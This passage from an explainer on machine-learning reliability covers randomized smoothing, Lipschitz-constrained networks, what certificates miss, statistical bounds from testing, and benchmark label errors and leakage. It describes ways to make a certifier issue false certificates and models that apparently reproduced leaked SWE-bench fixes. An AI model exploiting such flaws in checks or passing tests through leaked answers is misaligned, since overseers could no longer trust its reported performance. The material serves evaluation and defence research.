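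Randomized smoothing combines all three remedies. It takes a vote, as an ensemble does, and its score satisfies a continuity constraint. It also usually depends on data augmentation, because the certificate is useful only if the original classifier recognises pictures through heavy noise. On a CIFAR-10 picture, noise with $\sigma=0.5$ typically has a total length of about 28, more than 40 times the radius of 0.64 in the example. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy drops sharply if the classifier has trained only on clean pictures. Developers therefore train it on noisy copies, or first remove most of the noise with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise step by step.

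The votes on one picture are independent, unlike those of different models, because a random number generator supplies the noise. Taking more votes can therefore make the estimate of $p_A$ as precise as needed. But as with other votes by a single model, more votes won't help if the classifier gives most of the noisy copies the same wrong answer.

### What the vote costs

No one can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. Cohen and colleagues classify 100 noisy copies to find the most likely winner, then another 100,000 to estimate its share of the votes. From that share they calculate a lower bound on $p_A$, which is too high at most once in 1,000 times, and they set $p_B$ to $1-p_A$. If the lower bound isn't above one half, the system gives no answer. A test on 10,000 pictures could therefore be expected to produce up to ten false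 certificates. Hu and colleagues argue that even this rate is too high where security is critical, and they offer certificates that don't depend on chance.

The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies of a picture get the same answer, the lower bound on $p_A$ is 0.9993 and the radius is $3.2\sigma$. Using ten times as many copies raises the largest possible radius only to $3.8\sigma$, which for $\sigma=0.5$ is an increase from 1.6 to 1.9.

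*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports that certifying a picture with 10,000 copies took an average of 14 seconds on a modern graphics card. An ordinary prediction needs far fewer copies. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues classified an ImageNet picture in 0.15 seconds by taking a vote over 100 copies, but took 110 seconds to certify one with 100,000.

More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture. For one system that Sun and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, noise of 0.25 gave 86.6% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 57.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, but no certificates at a radius of 1. With noise of 1.0, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell to 48.0%, but certified accuracy was 19.3% at a radius of 1 and 4.9% at a radius of 2.

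Sun and colleagues therefore choose the noise level separately for each picture. A careless choice could invalidate the certificate, because a small change to the picture might also change the noise level. They proved that the certificate still holds if the level is constant throughout the certified region. To keep it constant, they use a second smoothed classifier to choose the level. This classifier has its own certified radius, and the final radius is the smaller of the two. The method takes about 60% more time than ordinary smoothing.

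### The best certified accuracies

The best recent results depend heavily on the size of the change. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) report some of the highest figures for smoothing in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They noticed that the diffusion model sometimes estimates the noise incorrectly and returns a picture unlike the original, so they searched for noise that made the restored pictures hardest to classify and trained the classifier on those pictures. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at a radius of 1 rose to 64%, compared with 59% for training on random noise and 54% for no extra training.

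| Dataset and system | Weights | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Certified accuracy (radius) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% (0.14), 68.6% (0.28), 55.8% (0.42) |
| CIFAR-10, smoothing by Hedayatnia and colleagues | Diffusion model and a small ResNet-110 | 75.2% | 69.6% (0.25), 62.8% (0.5), 46.6% (1.0) |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt trained for small changes | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% (0.14) |
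| ImageNet, LipNeXt trained for larger changes | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% (1.0) |
| ImageNet, smoothing by Sun and colleagues | 552 million (diffusion model) and 305 million (classifier) | 74.0% | 60.6% (0.5), 48.0% (1.0) |
| ImageNet, smoothing by Hedayatnia and colleagues | 552 million (diffusion model) and 87 million (classifier) | 79% | 74% (0.5), 64% (1.0) |

On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt is much more accurate than the smoothed classifier on unaltered pictures, and its certified accuracy is high for very small changes. Smoothing does better for larger changes. The smoothed classifier has a certified accuracy of 62.8% at a radius of 0.5, and therefore at least 62.8% at 0.42, because certified accuracy can't rise as the radius grows. LipNeXt's is 55.8% at 0.42. Hedayatnia and colleagues used a small classifier to compare their method fairly with earlier ones, and a larger classifier might do better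 still.

On ImageNet, smoothing is far ahead. Part of the reason is that it can use any classifier, including large pretrained transformers, whereas LipNeXt has to be trained from scratch with layers that satisfy the constraint. The exact size of the lead is uncertain, because Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet pictures, which gives their figure of 64% a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points. But Sun and colleagues report 48%, which is also more than twice LipNeXt's 22.4%.

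Both approaches have improved considerably. On ImageNet, smoothing certified 49% at a radius of 0.5 in 2019. Among networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant, the best earlier result that Hu and colleagues list for a radius of 1 is 14.2%. The gain at a radius of 0.14 was much smaller, from 40.7% for BRONet, a 2025 network with 86 million weights, to 41.2% for LipNeXt. LipNeXt did not use generated training pictures, as BRONet did, but it has more than 20 times as many weights.

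Larger networks may bring further gains. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues made LipNeXt four times as wide, which gave it about 16 times as many weights. Certified accuracy at a radius of 1 rose steadily from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding depth helped less and stopped helping beyond 64 layers.

A larger network also needs more data than a small dataset provides. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million weights and trained it only on the original CIFAR-10 pictures, its accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 81.5% to 85.0%, but its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.42 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. Adding generated pictures to the training data raised the larger network's certified accuracy at that radius to 54.9%.

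## What a stability certificate does not cover

If a model is wrong about an input, a certificate proves only that the model gives the same wrong answer to every input within the radius. For example, suppose the cat-or-dog classifier from the previous section, with $L=1$, gives a picture of a dog a "cat" score of 0.8. It is certain to answer "cat" for every picture within a distance of 0.8 from that one. A more confident mistake would have a larger radius. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying an answer as correct would require access to the right answer when the model is in use, which no current method comes close to providing.

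Certified robust accuracy counts only right answers, so it leaves out these stable mistakes. Few researchers publish the share of answers that are stable but wrong, but we can calculate it from the results of one paper. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) tested three small networks on 10,000 pictures each. Fashion MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing.

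| Dataset (radius) | Certified answers | Certified and right | Certified and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (0.3) | 95.74% | 95.40% | 0.34% |
| Fashion MNIST (0.25) | 83.65% | 79.54% | 4.11% |
| CIFAR-10 (0.141) | 46.12% | 35.95% | 10.17% |

The CIFAR-10 network was right on 57.7% of all pictures and on 78% of those with a certificate. Certified answers were more reliable than the rest, but more than one in five was still wrong.

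### One distance and one radius

A certificate covers only changes that are small by one measure, usually Euclidean distance. Many harmless changes are large by this measure. A typical ImageNet classifier receives 224 × 224 pixels with three values each, or 150,528 values. Raising each value by one level out of 255, which nobody would notice, moves the picture a distance of $\sqrt{150{,}528}/255\approx1.5$. This is more than 1, the largest radius for which the previous section gave ImageNet results.

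Moving or rotating an object changes the picture even more. Suppose a white picture contains a black vertical stroke 20 pixels long. Shifting the stroke one pixel to the right turns 20 pixels white and 20 black, so the new picture is a distance of $\sqrt{40}\approx6.3$ from the original. The model may well give the same answer after such a change, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

Some certificates limit the largest change to any single pixel value, rather than the Euclidean size of the whole change. A certificate of one kind gives only weak protection of the other kind. On CIFAR-10, a Euclidean radius of 0.5 covers changing all 3,072 values by the same amount only if that amount is at most $0.5/\sqrt{3072}\approx0.009$, or about two of the 256 brightness levels.

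No choice of radius solves this problem, because a change that matters can be as small as one that doesn't. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph is replaced with a pineapple, a change of size 19. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A classifier that is stable to every change of size 19 would give both pictures the same label, and one with a smaller radius might misclassify a picture after a change that people can't see.

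For text, the distance can be the number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. Brau and colleagues describe a 2025 method that certifies text classifiers against a given number of such edits. This number doesn't measure how much the meaning changes. Rewording a film review may change nearly every word but keep its meaning, and inserting a single "not" can reverse it.

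### When the right answer changes within the radius

If the right answer changes within the certified radius, the certificate guarantees a mistake. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, by altering digits without changing any pixel by more than a set limit of 0.3 or 0.4. For each of 100 test digits, a program allowed for small shifts and rotations, found the most similar training digit of another class, and used it to alter the test digit within the limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and original digits.

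When changes were limited to 0.4, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 37% of the digits altered by the program and 88% of those altered by hand. A classifier with a certified robust accuracy of 87% for changes of up to 0.4 still gave the original label to 96% of the program's digits. Its answers matched people's new judgments on only 63% of the program's digits and 12% of those altered by hand. The proof behind the 87% was valid, but it rested on the assumption that the original label stayed correct for all changes of up to that size.

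Enforced stability caused some of these errors. When the program's changes were limited to 0.3, people gave 21 of its digits a new label. An ordinary network agreed with them on a third of those digits, and a network trained adversarially against changes of up to 0.3 agreed on none. The sample is small, but agreement with people also fell as networks were trained against larger changes. Even networks trained against changes below 0.1 agreed less often than an ordinary one. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training data helped, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than the ordinary one.

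A better measure of distance could in principle prevent these errors. It would have to place every picture closer to all pictures with the same right answer than to any picture with a different one. With such a measure, one could classify perfectly by comparing a new picture with one example of each class and choosing the nearest. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding the measure is therefore as hard as classifying the pictures.

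This matters less for photographs at present, because their certified radii are small. The pineapple was 19 times as far away as the radius of 1 used for ImageNet. But on CIFAR-10, some researchers have trained networks to withstand changes of 32 levels to every pixel value, which are large enough to make a picture of one class look like one from another class.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

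Networks with certificates are usually less accurate on unaltered pictures. The largest LipNeXt network that Hu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 classified 63.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, even with generated pictures added to its training data. An ordinary network reached 78.9% in the mixup experiments of 2017. On ImageNet, the gap is about 20 percentage points when LipNeXt is trained to withstand small changes and about 36 when it is trained to withstand larger ones.

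Some researchers have argued that such a loss is unavoidable, which would be true if pictures of different classes were very close together. Suppose a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog are a distance $s$ apart. If a model classifies both correctly, their certified radii can't add up to more than $s$, because otherwise some picture between them would have to receive both answers.

The classes in the standard datasets are much further apart than that. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the distance from each picture to the nearest one of another class, taking distance as the largest difference in any pixel value. The smallest distance was 0.212 for CIFAR-10 training pictures, where researchers usually test networks against changes of 0.031. For a subset of ImageNet, with a few duplicates and very noisy pictures removed, it was 0.180,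 compared with a usual test of 0.005.

They also proved that a stable and perfectly accurate classifier exists whenever the classes are at least $2r$ apart. For each class $i$, let the score be

$$f_i(x)=\frac{\text{distance from }x\text{ to the nearest picture of class }i}{r},$$

and let the classifier choose the class with the lowest score. A picture of a cat has a "cat" score of 0, and all its other scores are at least 2. Moving the picture by less than $r$ changes each score by less than 1, so "cat" still has the lowest score. To build this classifier, however, a developer would need every possible picture of every class. The measured distances also describe only the pictures in the datasets, which don't include altered digits like those of Tramèr and colleagues.

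A network restricted to $L=1$ can still give accurate answers. *Pay attention to your loss* proves that such networks can draw boundaries between classes as complicated as those of any other network, and can reach zero error if the classes are separated. Brau and colleagues describe related proofs that certain designs with $L=1$ can approximate any single-output function with that constant as closely as desired, but they knew of no such proof for classifiers that output a list of scores. None of these results provides a way to find the right network by training.

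$L$ limits the slope everywhere, including where there are no pictures, which may be one reason for the loss of accuracy. *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (2020) shows that a network can be accurate and stable around every picture and still have an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant, because its scores may change steeply in the empty space between classes. Limiting the slope there can reduce accuracy while adding little stability.

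Another explanation is that the networks are too small. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke considered models with $p$ weights that fit $n$ examples, each consisting of $d$ numbers. If the labels contain some noise and the model fits them more closely than the best possible prediction would, then for many distributions its Lipschitz constant must be at least roughly

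$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

About $n$ weights can be enough to fit the labels, but the constant is then at least around $\sqrt d$. Keeping it near 1 takes about $nd$ weights. For the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, that is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million weights. This figure is only rough because the theorem leaves out constant factors and real pictures vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways.

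Size can't be the whole explanation, since some LipNeXt networks have more weights than this. Prach and Lampert also found, in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), that constrained networks could fit their training pictures with the required stability but still did poorly on new ones. They attribute this mainly to a shortage of data and constructed an example where the shortage is provably the cause.

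In their example, each input has many features that are either 1 or −1, and a fixed rule assigns one of two labels to every combination of them. Another feature also reveals the label, but its value is tiny. A classifier that reads only this feature is always right, but a tiny change to the input can erase it. A stable classifier has to learn the rule from the large features. If the rule was chosen at random, the label of one combination reveals nothing about the label of any other. With 26 large features there are about 67 million combinations, and a million training examples reveal the labels of at most 1.5% of them. The classifier can only guess the rest, so its average accuracy will be below 51% once an attacker has erased the tiny feature.

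Prach and Lampert found a milder version of this in the real pictures of CIFAR-10. The pictures vary so little in some directions that a stable classifier can't use those directions, yet an ordinary classifier can achieve high accuracy from them alone. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues found that networks trained for stability did much better on training pictures than on new ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap for two of the training methods. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to come mostly from the difficulty of learning a stable classifier from limited data, not from an inherent conflict between stability and accuracy.

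### Attention and language models

Certificates of this kind are hardest to obtain for language models, because standard attention has no Lipschitz constant. A small example shows why. Suppose a text consists of three tokens, each represented by one number: $t$, $a$ and $-a$. Attention replaces the first number with a weighted average of all three. In the simplest version, the weight of each number is proportional to the exponential of its product with $t$, so the output is

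$$\frac{t\,e^{t^2}+a\,e^{ta}-a\,e^{-ta}}{e^{t^2}+e^{ta}+e^{-ta}} .$$

At $t=0$ the three weights are equal, and the slope of this function is $(1+2a^2)/3$. For $a=10$ the output changes 67 times as fast as $t$, and for $a=100$ about 6,667 times as fast. Since $a$ can be any number, the slope has no upper limit. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proved this for attention in general.

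A bound exists if the inputs stay within a fixed range, but *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reports that it grows with the size of the inputs and the length of the text. Researchers have tried replacing the product with a squared distance or a measure of the angle between two tokens, but the bound for the squared distance still gets worse as the text gets longer. Many transformers also rescale the numbers for each token to a standard spread. When those numbers are nearly equal, a small change in them can have a very large effect on the result.

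In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) removed the rescaling from a language model with 145 million weights, weakened its attention scores and limited its weight matrices throughout training. With $L$ at most 10, the model predicted 21.2% of the tokens in new internet text correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. They matched the ordinary model only by relaxing the limits on the weights, which raised the upper bound on $L$ to $10^{264}$. A certificate requires a proven bound, and a certified radius calculated from this one would be zero for all practical purposes. The model's true constant is probably far smaller, because the largest number inside it was 160 on a large batch of text, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model.

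Other methods can certify some properties of language models without a bound on $L$. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) certified existing models on certain tasks to a limited extent. Its certificates guarantee performance on altered versions of an input but allow a set share of failures, such as 10%, which a certified radius would not. Certifying an individual input also requires access to its unaltered version. Additional training substantially increased the share of inputs that could be certified.

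For models that handle both images and text, researchers have mostly certified individual parts, such as the component that processes images. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), certifying how a whole model generates text or follows instructions "remains challenging".

### Errors in the certifying software

A certificate can be false even if the theorem behind it is valid, because the program that applies the theorem may have a bug. Tobler and colleagues found three ways to make a widely cited certifier, published by Leino and others in 2021, issue false certificates. In one, they trained an MNIST network with no protection against small changes, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last. These changes cancelled out, so the network's Lipschitz constant stayed essentially the same, but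 the program's estimate of it became far too small. The program reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. The researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified pictures, out of 10,000 in the test set.

The cause was a safeguard against division by zero. The program added a billionth to a number before dividing by it, which is harmless unless the number is that small. In another case, the program certified any answer where all classes had equal scores, although the slightest change to the input could change the answer. An attacker who knows the network's weights can search for such inputs. In the third case, rounding led the program to calculate a Lipschitz constant of zero for extremely small weights, which makes every answer appear stable at any distance.

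Even without these bugs, the power method, which is the usual way of estimating $L$, can produce false certificates. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it repeatedly by a layer's weight matrix and its transpose, and measures how much the matrix stretches the result. The measured stretch approaches the largest possible stretch from below, so stopping early gives a value of $L$ that is too low and a certified radius that is too large.

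Gram iteration, a method from 2023, approaches the same number from above. It uses the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, which is never smaller than the matrix's largest stretch. For a matrix that doubles horizontal distances and leaves vertical ones unchanged, the largest stretch is 2 and the first estimate is $\sqrt{2^2+1^2}\approx2.236$. Multiplying the matrix by its transpose squares both stretches, to 4 and 1, so the next estimate is the square root of $\sqrt{4^2+1^2}$, or about 2.031. Another round gives about 2.001. Stopping early makes the certified radius smaller than it could be, but never too large.

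Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration in a certifier written in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check a proof that the code meets its specification. The certifier calculates with exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. On their three test networks, the share of answers it certified was at most 0.3 percentage points below the 2021 program's. Calculating the bounds took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network, but each answer then took only about 8 milliseconds to certify. So far the certifier handles only simple networks. The proof also relies on the network calculating exactly, whereas real networks round their results.

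Rounding can invalidate a certificate even when its formula is simple and exact. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched just inside the edge of the certified radius for inputs that changed the answer. They succeeded in more than half of their attempts on random linear classifiers and in up to 15% on a neural network trained on MNIST. For these rates, ordinary software calculated whether each change was within the radius. When the researchers instead used a guaranteed upper limit on the size of the change, the rates were lower but still above zero.

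Many of these violations exceed the true radius only slightly, so they matter mainly to someone who relies on the guarantee being exact. But the errors can also be large, and subtracting a fixed safety margin doesn't always help. Jin and colleagues reduced the radius by 0.1 and found that attacks could still succeed. To solve this, they calculate a lower and an upper limit for every intermediate result, always rounding outwards, and certify only the smallest radius consistent with those limits.

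Faster training can make this problem worse. LipNeXt trains with reduced-precision numbers, and Brau and colleagues warn that the validity of its Lipschitz constant therefore depends on the arithmetic throughout the system, not just in the final certification step.

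## How much testing a low error rate requires

A stability certificate covers only one input, so developers have to test a model on a sample of inputs to learn how often it is wrong in general. If a model improved with an ensemble, data augmentation or a continuity constraint passes every test, that puts an upper limit on its error rate, but showing that the rate is very low takes a very large number of tests.

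### Passing every test

If a model's error rate is $\epsilon$ and the tests come independently from the data distribution, the model passes $n$ tests in a row with probability $(1-\epsilon)^n$. A model that is wrong on one input in 1,000 passes 1,000 tests 37% of the time, so a perfect score on 1,000 tests can't rule out that error rate. To find the rate that $n$ passed tests do rule out, set the probability to 5%:

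$$(1-\epsilon)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \epsilon=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A model with an error rate above $3/n$ would pass all $n$ tests less than 5% of the time. That is what 95% confidence means here, and it is not the same as a 95% probability that the model's error rate is below $3/n$. Drug regulators use the same rule, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If none of 1,500 patients has a certain side effect, the upper limit on its risk is 1 in 500.

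Requiring 99% confidence raises the 3 in the formula only to 4.6. The target error rate matters far more, and so does any failure along the way:

| Error rate to show (95% confidence) | Tests needed with no failures | With one failure | With ten failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 17,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 17 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 17 billion |

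No number of passed tests brings the limit down to zero, and the next section covers limits that hold whatever the tests show.

When a model fails $x$ of $n$ tests, the exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, gives both a lower limit $a$ and an upper limit $b$ for the error rate. For 95% confidence they satisfy

$$\sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom nk a^k(1-a)^{n-k}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom nk b^k(1-b)^{n-k}=0.025 .$$

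At the lower limit, a model would fail $x$ or more tests only 2.5% of the time. At the upper limit, it would fail $x$ or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Two failures in 1,000 tests give an interval from 0.02% to 0.72%. (The table uses only an upper limit, so it can spend the whole 5% on that side.)

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues applied this interval to the probability that a language model gives a harmful response to a particular request (*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, 2026). They saw no harmful responses when the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, was 0.7, but four when it was 1.0, so finding no harmful responses at one setting doesn't rule them out at another.

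Many evaluations use a simpler interval, the measured error rate $e$ plus or minus $1.96\sqrt{e(1-e)/n}$. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this interval has zero width when a model passes every test, because $e=0$. One set of tests they examined, on the use of software tools, has 20 questions, and a model that answers all 20 correctly could still be wrong 14% of the time. They prefer other intervals to the exact one because the exact one tends to be wider than necessary, but for a safety claim an interval that is too wide is better than one that is too narrow.

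They also warn against counting related questions as separate tests. Suppose 3,000 questions come in families of four, and a model always gets either all four right or all four wrong. Passing all 3,000 then counts as passing only 750 independent tests, so the upper limit on the error rate is 0.4% instead of 0.1%.

### Failure rates too low to test

Some systems need error rates far lower than those seen in ordinary evaluations. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years, so the requirement is not excessive.

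Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, calculated how long it would take to test for such rates. A system with one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour mission fails on average once in 10 billion hours. One copy would run for more than a million years on average before failing, and 10,000 copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure. Because a single failure is weak evidence, reliably distinguishing this system from one that fails ten times as often would require three failures, which would take the 10,000 copies an average of 342 years.

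Faster testing helps only some systems. The longer version of their paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculates that a system receiving one input a day could be tested to the same target in 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so tests of that length would save no time. Developers can test many copies of a language model at once, but someone still has to decide whether each answer is right. At one minute per answer, checking three billion answers would occupy 25,000 people for a year.

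Redundancy seems to offer a way out. Suppose three programs vote once a second, and each is wrong once in a million votes. If they fail independently, two or more are wrong together about three times in a trillion votes, and the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. Tests of a million or so inputs per program would seem to be enough. Without independence, however, the chance could be as high as 1%. Let $E_i$ be the event that program $i$ is wrong. The system fails whenever two programs are wrong together, so

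$$P(E_i\text{ and }E_j)\le P(\text{system fails}).$$

If a system's failure rate must be below one in a billion, so must its rate of joint failures. Measuring that rate directly takes as long as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the programs failed independently, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would most likely show no joint failure, and the programs would look independent. Knight and Leveson could reject independence only because their programs failed often enough for joint failures to appear.

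The same gap exists for the million-step Towers of Hanoi run. The voting formula implies that MAKER makes a wrong move about once in 93 million moves. The run had no errors in 1,048,575 moves, which shows with 95% confidence only that MAKER errs less than once in 350,000 moves. Confirming the formula's rate by testing would take about 280 million moves without an error, so that rate still depends on the assumption that votes err independently.

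### How far other evidence can help

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have a record of similar designs, or have added a simple safety mechanism that they can check by proof, such as one that stops a car. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out how much testing such evidence can replace.

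Their example is a driverless car. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. With no other evidence, showing that a car is at least this safe takes 275 million miles without a fatality, which is the familiar $3/n$. Suppose instead that engineers begin with confidence $\theta$ that the car meets a design goal of being 100 times safer. Zhao and colleagues considered every set of prior beliefs consistent with that statement and found the one least favourable to the car. In it, the car either only just meets the goal rate $g$ or is only just worse than the required rate $p$. After $n$ miles without a fatality, the confidence that the car is safe enough is then approximately

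$$\frac{\theta e^{-gn}}{\theta e^{-gn}+(1-\theta)e^{-pn}} .$$

If $\theta$ is 90%, this reaches 95% after 69 million miles, a quarter of the original distance. If $\theta$ is 10%, it takes 476 million miles, more than with no earlier evidence. Even the saving at 90% is small compared with the testing that remains: for a target of one failure in a billion, it reduces three billion tests to about 750 million. If $\theta$ is already 95%, the formula requires no testing, so the case for safety rests entirely on the earlier evidence. No amount of driving can support a claim that the car is safer than its design goal.

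Strong prior confidence is also hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded on all $n$ previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds on the next is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Reaching 90% takes eight successes in a row on similar projects, and a project counts as a success only if its product actually achieved the very low failure rate. They also show that engineers who want even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand, need that confidence almost from the start. Proofs can add confidence, but a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may leave out something that matters in use.

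### Wrong answers in the key

The calculations so far assume that the test's answer key is correct. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic language model, cites an estimate that at least 3.3% of the labels in ten standard test sets are wrong. At that rate, about 100 of 3,000 questions would have a wrong answer in the key. A model that answered all 3,000 correctly would be marked wrong on those, so a perfect score would mean that the model had given about 100 wrong answers.

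Something close to this has happened with RVL-CDIP, the usual test for sorting scanned pages into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed all 400,000 pages and found faults in 10.5% of the labels, including 1.5% where a page fits more than one category. Not counting pages that fit several categories, 9.2% of the test labels are wrong. The best published model disagrees with the test labels only 1.2% of the time, so it must repeat the wrong label on at least 8% of the test pages. It can learn to do this because the training labels contain the same mistakes. For example, about 31% of the "letter" labels are faulty, and most of those pages the reviewers could relabel are memos.

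A faulty answer key can also hide how good a model is. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts re-examine answers by leading models that had counted as failures. In three sets of problems from public sources, it attributes 148 of 152 of these failures to the question, the key or the grading program, and only four to the models. Hard tests are especially vulnerable, because choosing questions that models get wrong also selects questions with wrong keys. Guo estimates that about 36% of the labels in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult pictures, are wrong.

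### Leaked questions and repeated tuning

A model may pass a test because its training data contained the answer. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from public software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task description, for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a new setting with a particular name that the description didn't mention. The model's written reasoning included the name and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

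Near-copies can have a similar effect. Larson and Leach found that 35.2% of the RVL-CDIP test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages, often the same form with different entries. If a model passes 3,000 tests but 35.2% of them are copies or near-copies of its training pages, only about 1,940 are evidence of how it handles new pages, and the upper limit on its error rate for new pages rises from 0.10% to 0.15%.

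Even a secret test loses its value if developers use it repeatedly. A model that errs once in 1,000 inputs has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests. If developers try 20 such models and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, each model would have to pass about 6,000 tests. That correction is enough if the 20 models were chosen in advance, but if each model's results guide the next change, it has to cover every model the developers might have built.

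Heavy reuse of the same test is common. Of 34 papers that report document classification results on RVL-CDIP, 23 use no other test for the task, and one well-known model improved on its predecessor by only 0.19 percentage points. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that one leading reward model agreed with 78% of the test labels it identified as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. Either the model's training data included the test or its developers had tuned it too closely to the test, and the scores alone can't show which.

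### Inputs unlike the test

The bound covers only inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. The RVL-CDIP pages come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies and date from before 2007. Larson and Leach collected 1,002 other documents in 12 of the same categories, most of them newer and created on a computer. Classifiers that use only the image of a page lost up to 28 percentage points of accuracy on these documents, while classifiers that use its text lost 3 to 4.

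One reason may be that lawyers had stamped an identification code on about 92% of the original pages, while the newer documents have no such codes. A program given only features of the codes identified the right category 69% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing, and a leading model's accuracy fell 11 points when the researchers erased them. Even on the original pages, changing the software that converts the image into text changed the accuracy of the same type of model by 4.1 to 8.3 points.

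A small amount of unfamiliar input is enough to overwhelm a good test result. If a share $s$ of the inputs in use is of a kind that the tests left out, the model could be wrong on all of them, and the limit becomes

$$(1-s)\,\frac{3}{n}+s .$$

After 3,000 passed tests, the limit is 0.1% when $s$ is zero and about 1.1% when $s$ is 1%. Running more of the old tests barely changes the 1.1% limit.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much new testing a change can require. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a fatality and its makers want to use it in another. If they are 99% sure that the new city is no more dangerous for the car, they need another 19 million miles there to make the same safety claim. If they are only 80% sure, they need 170 million. The same figures apply if the car stays in the first city but its makers install new software.

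## What theory says about error-free learning

Developers can learn only so much about a model's error rate from testing. Other results limit how low the error rate can go, or what any training method can learn from a finite sample. These results rest on very different assumptions, and some of the most pessimistic have little bearing on the models people use.

### When the input does not determine the answer

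If the same input can have different right answers, the best a classifier can do is give the most probable one. Its lowest possible error rate is therefore

$$L^*=E_X\Big[1-\max_y P(Y=y\mid X)\Big],$$

known as the Bayes error. Suppose that 2% of photographs show a snake that could belong to either of two identical-looking species, and that it belongs to the commoner one 70% of the time. Any classifier that sees only the pixels is wrong on at least 30% of these photographs, or 0.6% of all inputs. Like the noise term for squared error, this limit applies to every function of the input, so none of the three remedies can lower it.

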